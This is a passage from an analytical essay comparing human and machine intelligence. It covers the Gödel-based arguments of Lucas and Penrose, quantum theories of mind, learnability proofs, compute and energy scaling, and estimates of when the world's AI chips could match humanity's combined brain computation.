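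Chalmers traces it instead to the assumption that she knows her own reasoning is sound. For any reasoner who is certain of never believing a contradiction, we can construct a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, they would know that they believed it but would also infer from S that they did not, which is a contradiction. The reasoner is certain of avoiding contradictions, so they conclude, "I do not believe S." But that is equivalent to S, so they come to believe S after all and fall into the contradiction. This argument does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so a person who was certain of being sound would have the same problem. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, similarly finds that Penrose's premises seem to be inconsistent, but attributes this to their reliance on an unrestricted notion of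 truth.

Not all critics of Penrose's argument defend AI. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and rules of thumb, not by working through every possible proof in order. But he thinks Penrose's argument adds nothing to the case against such a model. Feferman's own reason is a good objection to programming a computer to try every proof in order, but computers can also use rules of thumb.

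### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) reconstructs his argument using three sets of statements. F contains what a given machine can prove, K contains what an idealised human mathematician could ever prove, and T contains all the truths. Assume that everything in K is true. If some machine's F were the same as K, then F would contain only truths, and by Gödel's theorem it would miss at least one. K would miss it too, so there would be a mathematical problem that no human could ever solve.

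In a 1951 lecture, Gödel therefore concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both. He believed the first and rejected the second, but did not think he had proved either. The either-or conclusion itself has critics, and Avron (2020) lists several. The logician George Boolos objected that it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

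Koellner shows that Gödel's theorem alone does not prove that minds are not machines. He sets out formal assumptions about proof, truth and the idealised mind that are deliberately generous to Lucas. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of pure logic, although most of these are too long to write down with all the particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt proved that these assumptions are compatible with the mind being a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Timothy Carlson later proved that they are even compatible with the mind *knowing* that it is a Turing machine. They only rule out the mind knowing which one it is. A proof that minds are not machines therefore needs a further assumption, and neither Lucas nor Penrose states one.

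Lucas's argument requires the ability to know whether each system is consistent, which would itself be an extraordinary power. Koellner gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano Arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true when Koellner wrote, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

Lucas also claimed that a consistent machine cannot assert its own consistency. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that this depends on how one expresses consistency. Con(F) is a single sentence about all numbers, and Peano Arithmetic cannot exclude from "all numbers" certain non-standard objects that do not correspond to any real proof. Artemov instead treats consistency as an endless series of claims, one for each ordinary number, that the number does not encode a proof of a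 contradiction. He gives a procedure that proves each claim, and a single finite proof, within Peano Arithmetic, that the procedure always works. A machine can therefore check its own consistency in this sense. Con(F) and G remain unprovable, so Lucas could still point to a sentence that the machine cannot prove, but he could no longer say that only minds can examine themselves in this way.

The debate is also about an idealised mathematician with unlimited time. Real people will only prove a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Gödel's theorem doesn't address the practical question of whether anyone can find such a program without already having the theorems.

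### Quantum theories of mind

If thought is not computation, then the brain must do something physical that no computer can reproduce. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a conventional computer can calculate whatever a quantum computer can, though sometimes vastly more slowly. Penrose therefore proposed new physics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, and on measurement one finds only one of them. Penrose suggested that gravity causes this collapse, and that no computation can reproduce its outcome. A superposition would last for roughly

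t ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed states. The larger the mass involved and the further apart its possible positions, the sooner the collapse.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, the hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Each is 24 nanometres across and made of a protein called tubulin, whose units can switch between two states. According to their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), tubulins compute while in superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

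Orch OR also implies very large operation counts. Hameroff usually estimates about a billion tubulins per neuron, each switching about ten million times a second. That gives a single neuron 10^16 operations per second, as many as Sharma assumes for an entire brain. For 86 billion neurons, the total is 8.6 × 10^26 operations per second. If each switch took one FLOP to reproduce, even at the 10^12 FLOP per joule assumed in the previous section, a machine would need 8.6 × 10^14 watts, about 700 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022.

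The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, makes this count hard to accept. If every switch erased one bit, the brain would need at least 2.5 megawatts, more than 100,000 times the 20 watts it uses. To run on 20 watts, nearly all the switching would have to be reversible, discarding no information. The steps of a quantum computation are reversible, but only while the superposition survives, so the count can be right only if superpositions last long enough in a warm, wet brain.

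Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long that would be. Decoherence is the loss of a superposition through contact with the surroundings: anything that bounces off an object carries away information about where the object is, and this destroys any superposition of different positions. Tegmark first considered a neuron that is both firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would each have to be on both sides of the cell membrane, some 10 nanometres apart, and a single collision is enough to settle where an ion is. If each of N ions suffers Λ collisions per second, the superposition lasts about

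τ ≈ 1 / (NΛ)

which comes to 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark modelled a kink in the electrical polarisation that travels along the tube, and found that the nearest ion alone would destroy a superposition of two kink positions in about 10^-13 seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Even the kink needs 5 × 10^-7 seconds to travel the length of a short microtubule, so the superposition would disappear long before it arrived.

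Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski disputed the microtubule figure in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They objected that Orch OR involves superposed shapes of individual proteins, with much smaller separations than in Tegmark's travelling kinks. They also objected that his formula makes superpositions last less time at lower temperatures, the reverse of what experimenters observe. They calculated a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds and suggested that ordered water and gel around the microtubules might lengthen this by up to three orders of magnitude. *Quantum Models of Mind* defends Tegmark on temperature, arguing that the critics considered the wrong temperature regime.

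The reply weakens Tegmark's estimate as an objection to the theory, because he calculated the time for the wrong object. But the corrected time is still at least a hundred times too short for the processes Tegmark lists, and the shielding that would make up the difference is a conjecture. The physicist Henry Stapp avoided the problem differently. His *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which borrows Tegmark's title, defends a quantum theory of mind in which decoherence plays a constructive part. Stapp says his theory does not rely on the effects used in quantum computing, so it gives no reason to think the brain has a quantum computer's speed.

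Long-lived superpositions would not be enough to support the Gödel argument either. They would suggest that the brain is a quantum computer, and engineers can build quantum computers. Penrose also needs the collapse to be uncomputable and its outcomes to guide mathematicians towards truths instead of adding noise. Putnam observes that Penrose admits he cannot describe a physically possible brain that would do this.

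Philip Kurian's 2025 paper *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* also examines the protein fibres inside cells, but to estimate how much computing life has done, not to show that life is uncomputable. According to Lloyd and Reilly, Kurian obtained a lower bound by counting photons from superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together as a single quantum system. He obtained an upper bound, they explain, by assuming that living things devote their entire mass-energy, E = mc², to computation. Lloyd and Reilly's own total, based on chemical reactions, is about ten orders of magnitude above the lower bound and eight to ten below the upper one.

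The upper and lower bounds are 18 to 20 orders of magnitude apart, so they do little to settle how brains compare with machines. The upper bound depends only on mass, which makes it the same for a 1.4-kilogram computer as for a 1.4-kilogram brain. The lower bound would matter more if someone showed that the photons carry information that cells use in thinking.

### Is learning a mind from data intractable?

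Iris van Rooij and colleagues allow in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that human cognition may be a form of computation. But they argue that no one could produce a human-like system by training it on data, however good the method.

They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and can draw as many perfect examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some set limit, that meets this condition:

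Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The program only has to beat that rate by ε(n), a small margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as n, the length of the description of the situation, grows.

The proof shows that anyone who could do this quickly could also solve a problem already known to be hard. The problem is to decide, from samples of an unknown source, whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does better than chance, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution would provide fast solutions to a huge class of problems for which most computer scientists think none exist. The engineer's method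 would solve it easily by training a program on some of the samples and testing it on new ones, since the program would beat chance exactly when the source is predictable.

Faster chips would barely help with a problem intractable in this sense. If the time needed doubled whenever n grew by one, a computer a million times faster could handle an n only 20 larger in the same time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that machine learning will not produce human-like AI in the foreseeable future, and that existing systems are at best decoys.

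Michael Guerzhoy objected the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible source of data, including artificial ones that encode hard problems. But an engineer only has to learn from human behaviour, which may have structure that makes it much easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and considering the biases of particular learning methods, which make some patterns easier for them to find than others.

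This objection seems decisive against using the theorem as a forecast. Nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human, so the same reasoning would show that nobody can train a program to predict the behaviour of cats, or to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Programs have sorted such photographs well for years. Language models, which their developers trained in months, produce plausible human replies far more often than a random choice among all possible strings of text would. This falls far short of reproducing all of human cognition, but it exceeds the small advantage over chance that the theorem treats as out of reach. The theorem is still a fair reason not to assume that enough data will always produce a mind.

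### Lovelace's objection

An older argument, about creativity, comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered the objection that machines never do anything really new by doubting that people do either, since their original work may simply grow from what others taught them. He answered the objection that machines never surprise us by reporting that they often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us mistakenly suppose that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Lovelace's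 version of the objection rests on the same mistake. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will produce, and someone who writes a learning program may not be able to say what it has learned.

Turing also compared minds to a nuclear pile. Below a critical size, an incoming neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but above it the reaction sustains itself. Turing suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea, and he asked whether a machine could be made to respond with more. Lucas accepted that a sufficiently complex machine might do this, and might even answer its Gödel question correctly. But he wrote that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and that engineers would instead have created a mind out of valves and relays.

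This reply protects Lucas's thesis by how it defines "machine", but the thesis then loses most of its relevance here. If people could build such a system, it would hardly matter to them whether philosophers called it a machine.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Turing proposed that a Turing machine can calculate any function that a person can calculate by following a definite procedure. This thesis might not cover brains, since a brain might not be following such a procedure. The physical version of the thesis covers everything in nature, including brains. Lloyd and Reilly give David Deutsch's 1985 version, that a universal quantum computer could efficiently simulate any structure found in nature.

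If that is true, a brain cannot do anything that is beyond every possible machine, because it is a physical system of limited size and energy. Any lasting human advantage would have to come from the amount of computing a machine would need to match a brain. That amount could still be large, since "efficiently" only means that the work grows moderately with the size of the system, and simulating every molecule in a brain would remain far out of reach. If thought did depend on long-lived superpositions, a conventional chip might be impractically slow where a quantum computer was not.

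Lloyd and Reilly know of no physical or mathematical structure that violates the thesis, but it is a conjecture, and it is hard to say what would refute it. No finite set of observations could refute it alone, because some program can reproduce any finite record, if only by storing it. Randomness would not refute it either, because a machine can also have a random source. Lucas already allowed his machines one that ran on decaying radium atoms.

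A well-tested physical theory whose predictions no computer could calculate, even approximately, would be stronger evidence. A person or device that kept correctly answering a class of questions that no single program can solve, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, would also count, especially if it could not explain how. Waiting for the program to stop can confirm a "yes", but there may never be a conclusive way to check a "no", so even this evidence would build up gradually.

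Physicists can test whether gravity causes collapse. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for the faint radiation that a simple version of the idea predicts, carried out deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They did not find it, which ruled that version out. Other versions survive, including some that predict no such radiation. A positive result would have supported only the first part of Penrose's proposal. Physicists would still have to show that the outcomes of collapse are uncomputable, and neuroscientists would have to show that brains use them.

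## The case that machines win through speed, copying and scale

If thought is ordinary computation, people keep an advantage only while machines have too little computing power, and machines can gain computing power quickly. Sharma cites UN projections that the world's population will grow by a fifth, from 8.1 billion in 2024 to about 9.7 billion by 2050. The computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. At that rate, it grows by a fifth every ten weeks. People who expect machines to win therefore think that comparing one brain with one chip is misleading, because factories can make more chips, however many it takes to match a brain.

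### Advantages that grow with the hardware

Genewein and colleagues make this case in the most detail. An AI system's code and parameters describe it completely, and any digital computer with enough speed and memory can run them. Nobody has such a description of a brain. Genewein and colleagues list advantages that follow from this difference and grow as computers improve.

Faster chips let a machine finish a chain of dependent steps sooner, and extra chips let it pursue several lines of thought at once. Machines can also read far faster than people.

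People can keep only a handful of unrelated items in working memory, the information a mind has available while it works on something. A language model keeps the whole text of its current task in the computer's memory and can draw on any part of it for each word it produces. Adding memory makes room for longer texts, but Genewein and colleagues count very long texts among the things that today's models still handle poorly.

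The owner of an AI system can also move it to another computer, for example when better chips come out, or split it between several kinds of chip. A person's mind stays in the brain it grew in and dies when that brain does.

Copying is probably the most important advantage. A copy includes everything the original has learned, so a developer pays for the training once. At one byte per synapse, the lower estimate of the brain's synapse count gives 10^14 bytes, which a 400-gigabit-per-second link can send in 33 minutes. Raising and educating a second human expert takes more than twenty years. An owner can also pause a copy, restore it from a backup, or run a thousand copies for an afternoon and then delete them.

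Copies of a model can also share what they learn. During training, each copy computes a gradient, a list of how every parameter should change to improve its results on its examples. If a thousand copies process different examples, the computer can average their gradients and apply the result to all of them, so each copy benefits from the examples the other 999 processed. People, by contrast, have to put what they know into words, and their listeners have to reconstruct it.

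Averaging gradients works only when the copies are alike. Systems can also learn from recordings of one another's experience, but Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A system trained on footage of a driver braking may not see the child the driver saw, and so may learn to brake for the wrong reason. They also say that today's models are weak at continual learning, or learning while in use without a separate training run, so most of this sharing currently happens before a model goes into use.

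Genewein and colleagues concede that machines have some disadvantages. Analog computation, which represents quantities as continuous values such as voltages, could in principle use less energy than digital computation. Digital machines also have to convert between analog and digital signals whenever they sense or act on the physical world. Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little, so machines without that limit may not form them. An owner can still run many copies of a machine's software, though its energy use affects how many.

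### A faster clock and faster thought

Few neurons fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a modern AI accelerator's clock runs at about two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Signals travel along axons at roughly 1 to 100 metres a second. In optical fibre they travel at about 200 million metres a second, at least two million times faster.

Very little happens in one tick of a chip's clock, so a fast clock doesn't mean that a machine thinks millions of times faster than a person. An arithmetic unit completes about one small operation per tick, while billions of neurons work in parallel. The machine also has to fetch its data, and a Rubin chip needs 15 milliseconds, or 30 million ticks, to read its whole memory. If a brain-sized model fills its chips and every step of thought uses every weight, the model can take only about 67 steps a second, which is within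 the range of a neuron's firing rate.

Engineers can shorten the step by dividing the work among more chips. With ten times as many, each chip has a tenth as much to read, although the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. A model that uses only some of its weights at each step is also faster. Language models in everyday use write perhaps a hundred words a second for one user, about forty times the speed of speech. This advantage is far smaller than the ratio of the clock speeds.

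Faster signals also allow a machine to be much larger than a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. In that time, a signal in optical fibre covers 2,000 kilometres, so a computer spread across a large country could pass signals from end to end about as quickly as a brain does.

Faster thinking speeds up only the part of a job that consists of thinking. If waiting for the outside world takes up a fraction w of a project, and the machine thinks s times faster than a person, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

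1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting, the project can never go more than five times faster, however much the rest of the work speeds up. Genewein and colleagues include this among the limits on any superintelligence, since experiments on living things or economies run in real time unless a good enough simulation can replace them. Yet they also expect a superintelligence to do ten years of expert work at least ten times faster, which would be possible only if waiting took up at most a tenth of the original ten years. Much of mathematics would easily meet that condition, but a drug trial that has to follow patients for years would not.

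### Tenfold growth a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. These gains multiply:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute, or a factor of 10^10 over a decade. The world could then run 10 billion copies for every AI system it can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

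Because growth compounds, the ten-year figure is very sensitive to its inputs. Rounding annual growth down from 11.25-fold to 10-fold reduces it by a factor of three. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as one cited study found, annual growth is 22.5-fold and the ten-year figure is about 3 × 10^13.

The estimate assumes that hardware contributes 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold growth a year, which is higher than recent growth in the world's total supply of computing capacity. The capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Replacing 3.75 with 2.5 gives annual growth of 7.5-fold and a ten-year figure of about 6 × 10^8, less than 1/50,000 of the figure with faster algorithms. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate could be significantly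 higher or lower than theirs.

Individual developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why the leading AI developers cannot keep increasing their computing power faster than the world total for long. If the two leading developers have a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Soon afterwards, they can grow no faster than the total. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of gross world product, and would have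 to more than double every year for the total to quadruple.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed task by at least a factor of four each year, even if spending did not grow. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They call the likely result "cognitive industrialization", in which anyone can cheaply buy the mental work that today's best systems do, even if AI becomes no more capable. They add that some of the savings may disappear if useful work comes to require much larger models, or if rivals such as hackers and defenders keep increasing their use of AI.

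### All people against all machines

If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because data centres take time to install new chips. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, sales reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Allowing three months for installation leaves about 40 million in operation:

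(40 × 10^6) × (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s

Two other estimates roughly agree. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 60 large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of about 44 million, although some of the sites were still under construction. The other estimate starts from electric power. Epoch AI tracks 99 data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment, and put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026. That implies about 34 gigawatts worldwide. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing power to electric power, this comes to 30 million H100-equivalents, though newer chips do more computing per watt.

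These are peak speeds, and real workloads run slower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves out smaller chip makers and does not account for retired chips, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

The table shows when the machines' total would equal that of eight billion people. One column assumes that the machines' total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Another uses the faster average since 2022, 3.3-fold, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last assumes that spending stays at its 2026 level, no chips wear out, and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, their historical rate according to Epoch AI.

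| FLOP/s per brain | Eight billion people, FLOP/s | Machines' total as a share of people's | Parity at 2.5-fold growth | Parity at 3.3-fold growth | Parity with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | about 100% | now | now | now |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 1% | end of 2031 | late 2030 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 0.01% | end of 2036 | 2034 | 2057 |

As long as machines' computing power keeps growing, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold delays the predicted date of parity by only four or five years. This is the scaling view's best argument, because the conclusion that machines will overtake people fairly soon doesn't require settling how much a brain computes.

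This view depends on growth continuing. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Five more years at that rate would take it from $1 trillion today to about $14 trillion, or about 14% of the world's current economic output. If spending levels off instead, parity is delayed from 2031 to 2040 assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, and by two decades assuming 10^17. The later dates would also require far more efficient chips, or far more electricity than the world now produces.

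Using the tenfold growth in effective compute instead would bring parity at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain forward to the end of 2028, but would risk counting software twice, because Carlsmith's estimates already assume the right software. Better algorithms help to supply that software, so they make it more likely that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, but they don't add computing power on top of it. FLOP/s may, however, understate gains from better hardware design. Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of that capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

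All of humanity may be too high a bar, as in the Erasi equation, so the same comparison can be made with researchers alone. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. Suppose there are ten million now. If each brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the world's AI chips have about 800 times the researchers' combined computing power. At 10^15, the chips have eight times as much, and they passed the researchers around the end of 2024. At 10^17, they have 8% as much, and would match the researchers in late 2029 if growth stays at 2.5-fold a year. Chips can also run day and night, while a researcher on a 40-hour week spends less than a quarter of all hours on research.

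But most of those chips aren't used for research. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They used much of that share to serve customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

### What the world's energy could support

Sharma asks how far this growth could go before it ran into the energy supply. The idea comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses a galaxy's. Carl Sagan later turned these steps into a continuous scale:

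K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives K = 0.73.

Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale converts power into computation:

C = f × P × η

Here f is the share of a civilisation's power that goes to computing, and η is the efficiency of its machines, which Sharma sets at 10^12 FLOP per joule. The table gives Sharma's results for f = 1 and a brain-equivalent of 10^16 FLOP/s.

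| Civilisation | Power (W) | FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth in 2025 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^9 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 10^12 |
| Type II | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^38 | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Type III | 4 × 10^37 | 4 × 10^49 | 4 × 10^33 |

Sharma treats everything beyond Type I as a thought experiment. A Type I civilisation that used 1% of its power for computing would have the computing capacity of 10^10 brains, or about one per person.

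Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition today, because data centres used about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, leaving room for a roughly 400-fold increase. But Sharma's table shows that at today's efficiency the world's entire energy supply would provide only two billion brain-equivalents, a quarter of the number of people. Even at only 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, matching the whole human population would take 40% of the world's energy.

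More efficient machines would change this. Sharma considers three possible efficiencies for 2035 and assumes a population of ten billion. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, one brain-equivalent per person would take half of the world's present energy use. At 10^14 it would take 5%, and at 10^15 two per person would take 1%. The scale does not cover who would have access to this computing, which Sharma thinks may matter more than the totals.

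### Brain-equivalents are not minds

Performing as many operations as a brain does not make a chip think like one, so Sharma treats the totals as upper limits on what hardware could support. If 10^15 FLOP/s were enough to replace a researcher, the world's AI chips would have been able to do all human research since the end of 2024, but they did not do it in 2025. Perhaps a brain's work takes more computing than that, or the software was not good enough, or most of the chips were busy with other things. We cannot determine which from FLOP/s alone.

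Forty million H100-equivalents may match eight billion brains in FLOP/s, but their memory could hold far fewer different brains. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 40 million chips with that much each would hold 3.2 × 10^18 bytes. At one byte per synapse and 10^14 synapses per brain, that is enough for the synaptic weights of 32,000 different brains. Slower storage could hold many more, but chips cannot run a model at full speed from there. A machine population the size of humanity would therefore consist mostly of copies of relatively few minds, with many copies sharing one set of weights, whereas every person has a different brain.

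A group's output depends on how its members differ. A thousand copies of a model share its misconceptions, and if they all approach a problem the same way, they will mostly duplicate one another's work. Developers can vary the copies' instructions or train some of them as specialists, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent. They expect the gain to come from large organisations of AI systems, though they say researchers poorly understand how abilities emerge in such groups.

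The output of a human group doesn't grow in proportion to its size either. If, for illustration, output grew with the square root of a group's size, people's current hundredfold lead in computing power (assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain) would give them only ten times the machines' output. After parity, the machines' lead in output would grow just as slowly. Diminishing returns therefore help whichever side has less computing power, which at the moment is probably the machines.

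Some kinds of work already suit large numbers of AI copies. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Both jobs divide into many parts that copies can do separately, and a computer can test much of the result. Choosing a research question is harder to split up and harder to check by machine.

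The whole-population count also treats people and machines as rivals, although people own and use the machines. Genewein and colleagues consider but do not adopt a stricter definition of superintelligence that accounts for this, under which a system must perform as well alone as it does with help from a large group of people. Even machines with thousands of times humanity's computing power would not meet that definition if people's help still improved their performance.

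## How far energy limits machine intelligence

Every operation takes energy, so a shortage of power could stop machines' computing capacity from growing, however many chips factories make. Stiefel and Coggan's impossibly large energy requirement was for a copy of the brain's biology. Actual hardware needs much less energy, though large populations of machines would still need a substantial amount.

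### Operations per joule

Manufacturers usually quote a chip's peak rate, which it reaches only when every arithmetic unit is busy. The rate it sustains when running a real program is often several times lower. Estimates for the brain are closer to sustained rates, because they start from how often neurons fire in living animals.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, sustains 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) gives its efficiency as 60.9 billion FLOP per joule, which implies a power draw of about 30 megawatts. IT-Online reports that it reaches 16.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nine times its 64-bit speed, on a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, now leads the speed ranking with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026), and the most efficient system in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026)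 is KAIROS in Toulouse.

NVIDIA publishes the peak rates of a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. That comes to 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the site's other power use. The older H100's figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The mixed-precision row assumes El Capitan drew its usual 30 megawatts, and the brain rows assume 20 watts.

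| System | Kind of figure | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 64-bit, sustained | 6.1 × 10^10 |
| KAIROS | 64-bit, sustained | 7.3 × 10^10 |
| El Capitan | mixed precision, sustained | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| H100 chip | 16-bit, peak | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Rubin data centre | 16-bit, peak | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Rubin data centre | 8-bit, peak | 7 × 10^12 |
| Rubin data centre | 4-bit, peak | 1.4 × 10^13 |
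| Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | estimate | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | estimate | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | estimate | 5 × 10^15 |

At its 8-bit peak, the Rubin data centre is as energy-efficient as the human brain if the brain performs 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is near the middle of Carlsmith's synapse-counting range. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the data centre is 14 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, it is 700 times as efficient as the data centre.

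Peak rates, however, overstate the chips' efficiency in practice. Sharma assumes that chips sustain 10^12 FLOP per joule, and the brain is more efficient than that if it performs more than 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The brain is therefore probably more efficient than the chips, by a factor that could be anywhere from a few to a few thousand.

People sometimes make the margin look larger than this by comparing power draw without accounting for speed. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains by far the most efficient computers known and note that a brain draws less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. El Capitan draws as much power as 1.5 million brains, but if a brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, El Capitan's mixed-precision speed equals that of 1.7 million brains, which would make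 the two about equally efficient.

The result also depends on what is counted as part of each system. A brain needs a body, and a whole person uses about 100 watts, so counting the body cuts the brain's efficiency to a fifth. People also use energy to heat homes, drive and run factories. Humanity uses 20 terawatts in total, or about 2,500 watts per person, the same as one Rubin chip's share of its data centre's power.

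Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year. At that rate, their peak 8-bit efficiency would match that of a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s in about six years, and that of a brain performing 10^17 FLOP/s in about twenty. Physical limits could slow the trend before then.

### Landauer's limit and real circuits

At 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, one 8-bit operation uses 1.4 × 10^-13 joules. By Landauer's formula, that is enough energy to erase 50 million bits at room temperature. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers need not erase more than the 16 bits of input, so in principle the same energy is enough for three million times as many multiplications. Ordinary circuits also discard intermediate results at hundreds of logic gates. Even if that raises the count to 1,000 erasures per multiplication, the chip uses 50,000 times the minimum energy for those erasures.

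The brain is also far from the limit. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, each operation uses enough energy to erase almost seven million bits at body temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical best, because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. He contrasts this with the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins and which he considers a very energy-efficient biological computer.

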